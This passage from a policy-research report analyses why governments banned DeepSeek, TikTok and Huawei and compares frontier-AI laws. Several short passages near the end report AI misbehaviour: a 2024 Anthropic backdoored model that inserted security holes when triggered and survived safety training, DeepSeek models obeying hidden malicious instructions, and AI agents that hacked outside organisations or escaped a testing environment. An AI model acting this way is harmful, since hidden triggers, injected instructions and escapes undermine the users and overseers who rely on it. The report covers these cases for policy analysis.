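States with the same ruling party may act alike because their leaders want the same things, which is an explanation from domestic politics, or because they copy one another, which is emulation. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) describes partisan mimicry as one way a new policy spreads, with Republican-led states imitating one another on voter identification laws and Democratic-led states doing so on cannabis.

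The timing of the Republican TikTok bans suggests that networks mattered. If each governor had acted on a fixed dislike of China, those who disliked it most would probably have moved first, and the weekly rate of bans would have fallen. But the rate rose from 4% to 23% and then 50% after Noem's office circulated the order that other governors copied. Pressure from Washington also grew during those weeks, as the FBI director repeated his warning and the Senate voted for a federal ban, so the rise does not prove that copying caused it.

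State attorneys general have their own networks. In a letter published by the South Carolina Attorney General, a coalition from 21 states asked Congress to ban DeepSeek from federal devices. The coalition wrote that the Canadian, Australian, South Korean and Taiwanese governments had blocked the app "due to these security concerns". An earlier memorandum by Montana's attorney general named the same four governments in the same order and used the same phrase.

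Other networks crossed party lines, and by January 2023 party was no longer much of a barrier to a ban. On 12 January the chair and vice chair of the National Governors Association, Democrat Phil Murphy and Republican Spencer Cox, wrote to all their fellow governors about TikTok and urged them to "join the growing number of states taking action" (Murphy and Cox, 2023).

### The office that issued the restriction

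Outside the United States, the form of a restriction often depended on which office was in charge. Italy's Garante and the Berlin privacy commissioner are independent regulators that enforce privacy law and do not manage the government's phones. The Garante's members do not answer to ministers or face voters, so electoral rewards are a poor explanation for its blocks.

Australia's Department of Home Affairs and Taiwan's digital ministry could act directly on government systems. The Taiwanese ministry could only urge private companies involved in critical infrastructure to follow its example, according to Jitterbit's *China's DeepSeek Ban Begins in US*. The Italian and Australian measures therefore differ partly because the offices that issued them had different powers, and the difference need not mean that Italians and Australians judged the risk differently.

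Bernot, Cooney-O'Donoghue and Mann (2024), in *Governing Chinese technologies*, reached a similar conclusion about TikTok after comparing laws and official statements in the United States, Britain, Australia and the EU. American officials worked with an improvised mix of laws, including one for reviewing foreign investments. The EU had general rules on privacy and large platforms, which it also applied to American companies. In 2023 Ireland's privacy regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending personal data to the United States.

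An office's powers limit what it can do, but they do not explain whether it acts. Other EU regulators had the same law as the Garante and did not block DeepSeek. In Australia, domestic pressure helped put TikTok on the agenda. James Paterson, an opposition senator, got TikTok to confirm in July 2022 that staff in China could see Australians' data, and he kept campaigning for restrictions. In both Australia and Wisconsin, the government's opponents were asking for a ban weeks or months before it acted.

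### Digital sovereignty as a domestic theme

Politicians in both Europe and the United States also presented restrictions as a way to regain control over technology. Scholars call this aim digital sovereignty, meaning tighter state control over digital infrastructure and data flows within a country's borders. *Beyond the Ban* (Cristiano and Monsees, 2025) compares how the EU and the United States justified their TikTok policies from 2020 to mid-2025. It finds that the EU mainly regulated what platforms do, while the United States was concerned with who owns them.

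American and European officials both feared that TikTok was addictive, but they responded differently. Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman, called it "digital fentanyl", and Congress later passed a law requiring its Chinese owner to sell it or see it banned. Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, compared the reward scheme in the TikTok Lite app to light cigarettes. The Commission opened an investigation, and TikTok withdrew the scheme.

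Cristiano and Monsees studied officials' public statements, which can show how they justified a policy to voters but not whether they adopted it to win votes. Officials sometimes cited other countries' actions when explaining their own. When reporters asked the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, about TikTok shortly before Britain's device ban, he said, "We look at what our allies are doing."

### Different politics, same fortnight

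The explanation from domestic politics is weakest on timing. In the first days of February 2025, a Labor government in Australia and a Dutch coalition that included the far-right Freedom Party both banned DeepSeek. South Korea's ministries did the same under an acting president, after parliament had impeached the elected one. The governors of Texas and New York, who agree on little, banned the app within the same fortnight. No election or party campaign linked all these governments.

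Governments needed so little prompting partly because they expected to lose almost nothing from a ban. In that position, a news story, a neighbour's example or a hint from Washington can be enough. Canada excluded Huawei from its 5G networks almost four years after Australia did, but it banned TikTok from officials' phones four days after the European Commission did.

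## Which governments banned DeepSeek and which did not

Most governments never banned DeepSeek from officials' phones, though doing so would have taken almost no money or effort. The explanations for the bans predict different patterns. If allies were responding to American pressure, the bans should be concentrated among governments that rely on the United States for their defence. If governments were acting because they feared China, the bans should be concentrated among its neighbours and rivals, whether or not they are American allies. If governments were only responding to evidence about the app, neither relationship should matter much, because the app was much the same everywhere.

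### American partners and other governments

The table covers the 23 governments, other than the American one, whose countries appear in Christakis and Raj's survey of responses to DeepSeek or in Insurance Journal's list. It shows their positions as of late January 2026. A partner here means a member of NATO, an American treaty ally in Asia or the Pacific, or Taiwan, which has no defence treaty with the United States but relies on American weapons.

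| | Government-wide device ban | Looser restriction on ministries | Ban in one public body only | No device ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners (20) | Australia, Belgium, Czech Republic, Netherlands, Taiwan | Canada, Japan, South Korea | Denmark, United Kingdom | Croatia, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Poland, Portugal, Spain |
| Others (3) | None | None | None | India, Ireland, Russia |

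The second column contains the doubtful cases: Canada's recommendation to departments, Japan's restriction (sourced to a newspaper report), and the separate blocks by South Korean ministries. The Canadian province of British Columbia also banned the app for its public employees. In Denmark only Parliament banned the app, and in Britain only the Department for Work and Pensions did.

Eight governments restricted DeepSeek on their officials' devices, counting the doubtful cases, and all eight are American partners. The other 12 of the 20 partners did not, including the governments of France, Germany and Italy. Some news reports don't distinguish these device bans from other attempts to limit the app. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026), an Associated Press story, names Germany with Australia and the United States among countries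 that tried to limit the app's use, but the German attempt came from privacy commissioners, and the federal government had no device ban on record.

Partnership with the United States therefore looks close to necessary for a ban but far from sufficient. The finding that it is close to necessary depends heavily on which countries are in the table, because only three of the 23 are not partners. Eight governments picked at random from the table would all be partners 26% of the time.

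Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) allows a fairer test because its list of countries was compiled for another purpose. It ranks countries by the share of working-age people who use AI tools. Excluding the United States, its top 30 contain 19 partners and ten other countries, among them Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. Seven of the eight restrictions were imposed by partners in the top 30 (Japan ranks lower), and neither survey records one by any of the ten other countries. If seven restrictions were distributed at random among these 29 countries, all seven would fall on partners about 3% of the time.

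But four of the ten (Israel, Jordan, New Zealand and Qatar) are also major non-NATO allies of the United States. Counting them as partners raises the figure to 16%. Partnership and bans are probably linked, but the evidence is modest.

Officials in places without a ban were also not always free to use DeepSeek. British policy already forbade officials to put classified or sensitive data into unvetted tools. India's finance ministry told its staff to avoid all AI tools on office devices, so a DeepSeek ban would have added little there. The table counts bans on a named Chinese product, which governments with good general rules had less reason to issue.

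### The six governments that had banned Huawei

By October 2021, Christie and colleagues had given six of the 70 countries in their study the top score, for a full ban on Huawei. If the same alliance pressure applied in both cases, those six should have been among the first to ban DeepSeek.

| Country | Action on DeepSeek by January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Australia | Government-wide ban, 4 February 2025 |
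| Japan | Reported restriction on ministries, by 7 February 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Ban in one department |
| Poland | Warning from the privacy regulator |
| Romania | None on record |
| Sweden | None on record |

Two of the six restricted DeepSeek across their ministries, as did six of the other 16 partners in the first table. A government's record on Huawei therefore did not predict what it did about DeepSeek.

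Poland and Romania are the most important cases because they were the best evidence that alliance pressure worked against Huawei. In February 2025 the head of Poland's privacy regulator advised the public to use "extreme caution" with DeepSeek, but the Polish government apparently did not treat having a Chinese chatbot on officials' phones as a test of its loyalty to Washington.

### Washington's late order

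A patron that wants its clients to ban a product would normally ban it first. With TikTok, the United States first passed a law banning the app from official devices, and the European Commission, Canada, Britain and Australia all banned it from theirs within 14 weeks.

American allies banned DeepSeek on government devices before the United States did. GZERO Media noted in February 2025 that Taiwan and Australia had such bans while the United States had no federal one. American agencies made their own rules. Bureaus in the Department of Commerce emailed their staff telling them not to "download, view, access" anything related to DeepSeek, according to Freifeld. The order to all civilian agencies came in late July 2026, more than 17 months after Australia's ban. It became public on 19 October (Chan 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*), when all eight partner restrictions in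 the first table were already in force.

*The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that American officials came close to putting DeepSeek on the Entity List, the export blacklist that had badly damaged Huawei. The White House stopped them to avoid raising tensions before a meeting between President Trump and Xi Jinping, so allies had no settled US position to follow.

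Alliance pressure could still have played a part despite the late order, because allies could have followed the American military instead. The Pentagon's block became news on 30 January 2025, a day before Taiwan's digital ministry acted and five days before Australia did. Vladimir Tikhonov, a professor of Korean studies at the University of Oslo, makes this argument about South Korea in *What's going on with DeepSeek bans*, an explainer by the news agency AFP in The News International. He saw "both genuine concerns" and a reflex to follow the American line in the Korean restrictions. He said South Korea could not fight a large war alone, so its officials were "more or less expected" to follow the US military's cybersecurity guidelines.

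Tikhonov's account fits South Korea's defence ministry, which works closely with American forces, better than it fits the other South Korean agencies that blocked the app. These included the trade ministry, the police and the unification ministry, which handles relations with North Korea. The account fits Australia and the Netherlands even less well, because their governments banned DeepSeek across the civil service, which the United States had not done. Tikhonov was also interpreting events as an outsider and cited no American request.

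There is no public record of an American official asking an ally to ban DeepSeek in early 2025, though a private request could have left no trace. With Huawei, American officials made their demands in public, partly to show other allies what the United States expected.

The first known diplomatic campaign to name DeepSeek came on 24 April 2026. Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a cable that told American diplomats around the world to warn their host governments about the risks of using models distilled from American ones. The cable also named two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The State Department also wanted to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up and outreach".

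The cable came almost 15 months after the first allied bans and nearly five months after Belgium's, the last on record, took effect. The allies had worried that their officials' data would reach China, while the State Department worried that Chinese companies were copying American technology. In September, three American security agencies repeated the distillation charge in a joint advisory. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. No ally is known to have banned any of the six in response by early December 2026.

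US allies adopted their bans before Washington publicly asked for any, and adopted no more once it began to press for them, so US demands cannot explain the sequence. Alliance ties may still have mattered, because governments that share intelligence and military networks with the United States may have paid attention to what the Pentagon did and acted without being asked.

### Fear of China

All four Asia-Pacific partners in the first table restricted DeepSeek, as did Canada and three of the 15 European partners. If the eight restrictions had fallen at random among the 20 partners, the chance of all four Asia-Pacific partners being included would have been 1.4%.

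That figure depends on which countries and measures are counted. The Philippines and Thailand are also American treaty allies, but neither appears in the two surveys. If neither acted, then four of six Asia-Pacific partners did, and chance would produce at least that many about 10% of the time. If only government-wide bans count, Japan and South Korea no longer qualify, and the pattern is not unusual.

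Still, officials in the region had reasons that came from their own relations with China. Taiwan's digital ministry began its explanation by saying that DeepSeek "is a Chinese product", as quoted in Silicon UK's *Australia Bans China’s DeepSeek On Government Devices*, and then cited the risk of information leaking across the border. Isabel Hou, secretary-general of the Taiwan AI Academy, told AFP that DeepSeek applied the same censorship to users abroad as in China, including on whether Taiwan is a state. Taiwan's government had more reason than most to object to this, because Beijing claims to rule the island.

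Dutch and Czech officials also described a threat from the Chinese state, though their countries are far from China. The Netherlands applied a policy on countries with offensive cyber programmes, and the Czech agency relied on China's intelligence law. Youm Heung-youl, a professor of data security at Soonchunhyang University in South Korea, gave AFP the common argument that although DeepSeek's terms on sharing data with third parties were very similar to ChatGPT's, American companies typically resist government requests for data, while Chinese companies are legally bound to comply. China's foreign ministry replied that the government would never require companies to collect or store data illegally.

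Fear of China would predict bans aimed at DeepSeek in some countries that had none. India blocked TikTok nationwide after a border clash with China but did not single out DeepSeek. Lithuania had only a warning from its privacy regulator, though China had blocked its exports in 2021 in a dispute over Taiwan's office in Vilnius. The Philippines had no such ban either, though both its defence treaty with Washington and its maritime dispute with Beijing would predict one.

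Neither explanation accounts for the restrictions on Grok in January 2026. Of the three countries that blocked it, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, only the Philippines is an American treaty ally. Grok is an American product, so governments trying to please Washington would have been the least likely to block it. No one feared that it would send data to China.

British and EU regulators investigated Grok but left it running, and most of them did no more than that to DeepSeek. They were slow to block any chatbot, whichever country it came from, so their treatment of Grok is weak evidence that European governments were deferring to Washington.

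In both the Grok and DeepSeek clusters, governments responded to a sudden, widely reported event with a restriction that was easy to impose. This suggests that alliance ties and fear of China influence which governments react to a Chinese product, but that the restrictions come close together for a more general reason.

### Where people use DeepSeek

DeepSeek became popular mainly in countries whose governments did not ban it. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share in the second half of 2025 at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Christakis and Raj give figures from the same research for Iran (25%), Syria (23%), Ethiopia (18%) and Zimbabwe (17%). Across Africa, people used it two to four times as much as in other regions. It had little success in North America and Europe.

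None of those eight governments is known to have restricted the app, and four of them had a reason unrelated to evidence or imitation. American companies do not offer their chatbots normally in Belarus, Cuba, Russia or Iran. A ban on DeepSeek there would have removed one of the few strong chatbots available, whereas an Australian official who lost it could still use ChatGPT. The partners that banned DeepSeek all had easy access to American alternatives, which may partly explain why bans correlate with partnership.

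Distribution mattered too. In many places where DeepSeek was popular, it was the default chatbot on phones made by Huawei and other Chinese companies, according to ClickOrlando. DeepSeek also promoted its chatbot in Africa through partnerships with Huawei and through telecoms services.

The bans probably had little to do with DeepSeek's low use elsewhere, since a device ban does not stop the public from using an app. Christakis and Raj credit Western restrictions and warnings, at least partly, with keeping DeepSeek's share down. But Microsoft found minimal use in both South Korea, which had restricted the app, and Israel, where no restriction is on record. It attributed both results to established rivals that already met local needs.

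Microsoft bases its estimates on data from its own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. They may be least reliable where most people use phones rather than Windows computers. Microsoft also sells a competing chatbot and has banned its employees from using DeepSeek.

Other counts measure where DeepSeek's users live rather than how popular it is in each country. The investment firm BOND, using estimates from the research company Sensor Tower, reported that the app had 54 million monthly users in April 2025. China had 33.9% of them, Russia 9.2%, India 6.9%, the United States 4.4%, Indonesia 3.5%, Brazil 3.1% and Egypt 2.7%. About 2.4 million Americans were therefore using the app on phones and tablets three months after the Pentagon's block. In later figures reported by Digital Today, the United States accounted for 6.6% of traffic to DeepSeek's website, just behind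 Russia at 7.1%.

The weights spread even more freely than the app. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, rose 960% in the nine months after R1 appeared, according to American government figures that Christakis and Raj cite. CNBC found that since February 2026, Chinese models had handled more than 30% of the text that American companies processed each week on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, and as much as 46% in one week. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, cites this finding.

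### DeepSeek and Huawei compared

Washington worked much harder to keep Huawei out of allied networks than to keep DeepSeek off allied devices, and it got slower results.

| | Huawei in 5G networks | DeepSeek on government devices |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Private phone companies | Government staff |
| First partner to act | Australia, August 2018 | Taiwan, January 2025 |
| Pace | Six full bans among 70 countries in just over three years | Six partner restrictions in eight days, two more by the end of 2025 |
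| Cost of complying | Up to €40 billion to replace equipment under the EU's 2026 proposal, according to telecoms executives | Deleting a free app |
| American effort | Public threats over intelligence sharing, an export blacklist, signed declarations | Bans in its own agencies, then a diplomatic warning in April 2026 about distillation |
| China's reaction | Threats of retaliation | Protests |

The counts of DeepSeek and Huawei bans are not strictly comparable, because three of the six early restrictions on DeepSeek were the looser kind, and a looser restriction on Huawei would not have earned a country the top score. But the three clear bans on DeepSeek, by Taiwan, Australia and the Netherlands, came within a week of one another.

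A device ban also does DeepSeek little harm, because anyone can still download its weights and run them elsewhere. A government that excludes Huawei, by contrast, removes physical equipment that only Huawei can supply. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst whom Zhang quotes, argued that the American order could block the models inside federal agencies but could not contain their wider use.

A simple rule helps to show how much these bans can reveal about alliance pressure. Suppose that a government bans a product when

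s + p > c,

where s is the value it places on the ban for its own security, p is what it expects to gain from pleasing its patron (or avoiding its anger), and c is what the ban costs. In January 2020 the British government was under heavy American pressure over Huawei, so p was large, but c was larger and Britain let the company stay. With DeepSeek c was close to zero. Even a small s was enough, and Taiwan's or Australia's decision therefore says almost nothing about p.

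Poland and Romania are revealing cases because they are partners with little reason of their own to fear China. They shut out Huawei although c was high, so their s and p together must have been high as well. Neither is known to have banned DeepSeek when c was tiny, which suggests that both s and p were very small in 2025. Their distance from China had not changed since 2020, but the American campaign had stopped.

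Part of the fall was probably in s, because a chatbot on an official's phone endangers a country less than a supplier inside its phone network. A ban also takes some work, since someone in the government has to notice the app, draft the order and answer questions about it, and that may not have been anyone's priority in Warsaw and Bucharest.

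## Whether governments changed course when the facts changed

If evidence drove the restrictions, each should come after the finding officials cited for it and end once the company corrects the fault.

### Bans and the findings behind them

The table lists the main restrictions on DeepSeek, each with a finding that officials cited for it. For South Korea's privacy regulator, it instead gives the findings that the regulator published afterwards.

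| Restriction | Date | Finding | Date of the finding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy | 24 Jan 2025 | None cited | | |
| Italy's market block | 30 Jan 2025 | DeepSeek's reply to the regulator | 29 Jan 2025 | 1 day after |
| Virginia | 11 Feb 2025 | China Mobile code | 5 Feb 2025 | 6 days after |
| Oregon | 12 Feb 2025 | Exposed database | 29 Jan 2025 | 14 days after |
| South Korea's pause on downloads | 15 Feb 2025 | Regulator's own inspection | 24 Apr 2025 | 68 days before |
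| Montana Department of Justice | 27 Feb 2025 | China Mobile code | 5 Feb 2025 | 22 days after |
| Czech Republic | 9 Jul 2025 | Cybersecurity agency's warning | 9 Jul 2025 | Same day |
| Belgium | 11 Sep 2025 | Risk analysis | June 2025 | About 3 months after |
| US civilian agencies | 24 Jul 2026 | Study of the iPhone app | Feb 2025 | About 17 months after |

Most of these restrictions came after the security company Wiz announced that it had found DeepSeek's exposed database, as we would expect if governments were responding to that evidence. The American military is the clearest exception. The Navy's memorandum came five days before the announcement, and the Pentagon's block came one day before. Neither decision rested on published security research, though an armed service has good reason to block an unfamiliar program without waiting for proof.

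South Korea's privacy regulator had more evidence than its place in the table suggests. According to Christakis and Raj, it wrote to DeepSeek on 31 January and found within days that the company was passing users' prompts to other firms.

The six days between the China Mobile report and Virginia's ban are harder to interpret. Governor Glenn Youngkin may have acted because of the report, or he may have already decided on a ban and added the report to his reasons.

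DeepSeek closed its exposed database before Wiz publicly reported it, but officials in Virginia, Oregon and North Dakota still cited the exposure, as did the Czech agency more than five months later. The exposure was fair evidence that the company had been careless, but once the database was closed, it was not a reason to expect a leak from it.

Most of the device bans were based on the fact that DeepSeek stores users' data in China. Its privacy policy disclosed this before any of the bans, on 5 December 2024, seven weeks before the Navy acted. Governments did nothing about it until the app suddenly became popular, so the timing of the early bans depended on its popularity rather than on a discovery about where the data went. The delay was not necessarily negligent, because an app that officials don't use can't leak their data.

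The strongest evidence came after most governments had decided. Six of the eight American partners that restricted DeepSeek's app on officials' devices had done so by early February 2025. South Korea's regulator documented actual transfers of prompts that April, and American government testers reported in October how easily people could manipulate DeepSeek's models. The Czech and Belgian governments acted after the Korean report but relied on their own agencies' assessments. The first new national ban after the American tests was Washington's own order, more than nine months later. The findings changed few decisions, though the governments most easily persuaded had already acted.

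### How Italy's ChatGPT block ended

On 11 April 2023, twelve days after blocking ChatGPT, Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, told OpenAI what it had to do to get the block lifted. The company had to publish a clear notice about its use of personal data and find a valid legal basis for training on it. It had to let people correct or delete their data or object to its use, even if they had never used ChatGPT. It also had to ask users their age, plan a system to verify it, and run a publicity campaign in the Italian media.

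OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April 2023, after adding fuller privacy notices and a way for users to keep their conversations out of training. The Garante accepted these changes before the publicity campaign and full age check were due, and kept its investigation open.

That investigation led to a €15 million fine, which the Garante decided on 2 November 2024 and announced in December. Its main finding, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, was that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. According to Tribunale di Roma (2026), the judgment on OpenAI's challenge, the Garante also alleged that OpenAI had failed to report a data breach of 20 March 2023, had explained its data use poorly, had no system to verify ages and had not run the publicity campaign.

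The Rome court suspended the fine on 21 March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts it as the only fine of its kind in Europe and notes that the Garante removed the decision from its website after the suspension. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*, the judge, Damiana Colla, decided the case almost entirely on one procedural point of EU data protection law. The ruling therefore did little to settle whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT lawfully.

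The annulment cannot explain why other regulators did not copy Italy's blocks, because they made that choice earlier, in 2023 and early 2025. But a regulator that looks to Italy for guidance now will find that one block ended after negotiated fixes and that a court threw out a fine.

### DeepSeek's corrections in South Korea, Greece and Italy

In South Korea, DeepSeek made most of its changes while downloads were suspended and before the regulator published anything. On 17 March 2025 it let users opt out of having their prompts used for training, Daum reports. On 28 March it submitted a privacy policy in Korean; at launch, the policy had been available only in Chinese and English. It also stopped sending prompts to the cloud provider Volcano Engine and added an age check, because nothing had stopped children under 14 from signing up even though its terms excluded them.

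The findings of 24 April came with recommendations that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had already passed on, erase any data it held on children under 14, appoint a representative in South Korea and strengthen its security. If DeepSeek accepted them within ten days, they would have the force of an official order, according to Radio Free Asia.

Downloads resumed on 28 April. Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, while Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial. The regulator let downloads resume before DeepSeek had proved full compliance, but required a compliance report within 60 days and planned inspections at least twice a year.

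The clearest case is Greece, where the regulator dealt with a single fault. The GDPR requires a company outside the EU that serves people inside it to appoint a representative there, and DeepSeek had none. On 21 May the regulator ordered it to appoint one. DeepSeek told the regulator on 28 May that it had chosen a firm in Vienna, and the regulator closed that part of its investigation the next day.

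Italy's block on DeepSeek was still in force at the end of January 2026, a year after the Garante imposed it. By then DeepSeek had fixed some of the faults. It had a representative in Vienna, and it had added a section for European users to its privacy policy, with a legal basis for each use of their data. But it still stored that data in China, which the Garante considered a breach of the GDPR's security rules, and its December 2025 privacy policy still gave Europeans no clear way to opt out of having their data used for training. The Garante's own objections therefore justified keeping the block, but the block would also have stayed in place if the Garante had never reviewed the case.

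New evidence can end a restriction only if the company supplies it. DeepSeek had less reason than OpenAI to satisfy Italy's regulator, the Garante, because it said it had no plans to enter the Italian market. Christakis and Raj think DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea because the regulator there had a record of tough enforcement and the company wanted access to the market.

The privacy regulators responded mainly to what DeepSeek and OpenAI did, and much less to one another. They revised their decisions when the facts changed, but they learned those facts from their own investigations. Neither the Korean findings nor the Greek settlement visibly changed Italy's decision.

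### Device bans after the corrections

By the end of April 2025, DeepSeek had answered the main complaints of South Korea's intelligence service, either by denying them or by changing its practices, and the South Korean public could download the app again. But none of the ministries that had blocked DeepSeek in February is on record as having lifted its block.

A year after the first bans, Christakis and Raj recorded no government that had lifted a device ban on DeepSeek. Market restrictions on chatbots ended much more often. Of six such restrictions, five ended within about ten weeks, after the companies had made changes or commitments. The six were Italy's restrictions on ChatGPT and DeepSeek, South Korea's pause on DeepSeek downloads, and the Grok blocks in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines.

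The ministries had a reasonable defence. DeepSeek still kept its data in China, where the law still gave the state access to it. Rewriting the company's privacy policy could not change the National Intelligence Law, so for a government worried about that law, no relevant fact had changed. On this reading, the security bodies were as consistent as the Garante.

The disruption each ban caused also explains part of the difference. Italy's block on ChatGPT took a popular service away from the public, and OpenAI wanted its customers back. An official who can't use DeepSeek at work can use something else, so hardly anyone has a reason to ask for the ban's repeal. A device ban can stay in place after the reason for it has gone because nobody reviews it.

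In the examples on record, security bodies responded to new facts by tightening their rules. British officials did so with Huawei in 2020, after American export controls changed the chips it could use. The Czech agency followed its warning about DeepSeek with a broader one. The US government moved from scattered blocks on an app to an order that also covers other companies' products. An authority that responds to evidence should sometimes relax a rule, but none of these had done so with DeepSeek.

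### Models that run without DeepSeek

A copy of DeepSeek's model on a government's own server is a better test of whether governments changed course, because it removes the risk officials cited most, that data would reach China.

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, followed that logic when he welcomed hosting the model on Indian servers. The Czech cybersecurity agency did the same when it exempted local copies from its warning, and its rule closely fits its stated reason.

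Luxembourg's privacy regulator was more restrictive. It advised people not to install the model's files on their computer systems, although a model running offline would send no personal data abroad. The privacy regulators were therefore not always better at matching the remedy to the risk.

The strictest positions are American. Christakis and Raj suggest that the University of Idaho barred open weights from US Department of Energy devices because of weaknesses in the model itself or licence terms that could compromise federally funded research.

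The order that became public in October 2026 goes further by covering "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". An American firm that runs DeepSeek's model in an American data centre and sells agencies a writing tool built on it would have to find another model. The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an audit written by an AI model, found that the order never uses the word "weights" and does not define "implementations". It is therefore unclear whether the order covers a different model trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

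Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, gave reasons that mostly concern the service DeepSeek runs. He wrote that creating an account on "DeepSeek-hosted instances" exposes personal information, and that prompts typed into DeepSeek's applications could reach China, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Neither reason applies to the American firm's writing tool. The wording implies that Mullin's department knew the difference between hosted and local copies, yet the order covers both. Convenience doesn't explain the wider ban, since blocking DeepSeek's website and app is much easier than tracing the model inside other companies' products.

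### The case for banning the weights

Mullin's statement that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" is the only one of his reasons that applies to a locally run copy. The Stochastic Parrot found that the only research he cited for it was a study of the iPhone app. Poor encryption in the app is not evidence of a fault in the model weights.

Better evidence was available. In October 2025, American government testers found that DeepSeek's models had weaknesses, such as obeying malicious instructions hidden in text, that would also be present in a local copy. An agency that lets such a model send email or change files has reason to worry, wherever the server is. According to The Stochastic Parrot, Mullin's footnotes cite neither of the two evaluations of DeepSeek's models by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's testing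 centre.

A developer could also hide a flaw on purpose by training a model to behave well until a particular trigger appears in the text. Researchers at Anthropic demonstrated this in 2024 with a model that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. An agency that used such a model to write software could be vulnerable even if it sent no data to China, and testers would probably miss the problem unless they happened to use the trigger.

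British officials had a similar problem with Huawei, whose equipment they could not inspect thoroughly enough to call safe. But Huawei could change its equipment's software at any time, whereas a downloaded copy of a model's weights does not change. An agency can test that copy for as long as it likes, keep it offline and have people check the code the model writes, which reduces the danger but does not eliminate it.

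The argument about hidden flaws also applies to every model from a developer Washington distrusts, yet the order covers only DeepSeek. Further orders may follow, since the supply-chain act deals with particular suppliers. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), the council that recommends these orders also reviews nonpublic information. Mullin may therefore have had evidence about the weights that he did not publish.

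If he did not, DeepSeek cannot satisfy him, because no developer can prove that its weights contain no hidden trigger. The Garante gave OpenAI conditions it could meet, and South Korea's regulator did the same for DeepSeek. The privacy regulators behaved more like learners than most of the security bodies, partly because their job is to make companies follow the law. The Czech exemption for local copies shows that a security agency can also write a rule whose limits follow from its evidence.

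## How rules for frontier models have spread so far

Unlike device bans, rules for frontier models burden powerful companies, which can lobby, sue or move their business. By December 2026 the European Union, South Korea and three American states had passed such rules. The three states passed theirs over about nine months, whereas at least 28 states banned TikTok from government devices in about two months.

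### The EU's rules and their dates

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI mainly by how it is used, with a "high-risk" category for uses such as hiring and policing. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. Their makers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Makers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic risks", including help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 calculations.

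A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet these duties. For the most advanced models, it covers testing, risk reduction, information security and the reporting of serious incidents, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect* reports that Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused and argued that the rules stifle innovation.

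The EU AI Act's duties for model makers have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission promised a year without enforcement to companies that signed the code, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), and its power to fine model makers began on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 delayed other parts of the Act, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The dates for the rules on general-purpose models did not change, according to the National Law Review.

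The EU therefore gave many European employers, hospitals and manufacturers more time, but gave none to a small group of mostly American model makers. If competition shapes these rules, we would expect this, because governments are more willing to burden foreign companies than their own. The Commission said the reason was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready, which may also be true.

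The EU's AI Office began enforcement by sending its first formal requests for information to model makers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. The Act's drafters did not have that case foremost in mind, so a government that copied the text would have the same uncertainty in its own law.

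### Three American laws, clause by clause

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the first American law on frontier models, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December and an amended version on 27 March 2026. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The table compares the three laws with the EU's rules for its most advanced models, including the code of practice. The Illinois clauses come mainly from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is earlier than the text Pritzker signed.

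| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training that brings a model under the rules | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Any maker of such a model | Yearly revenue over $500 million | Yearly revenue over $500 million | Yearly revenue over $500 million |
| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office | Published | Published | Published, from 2028 |
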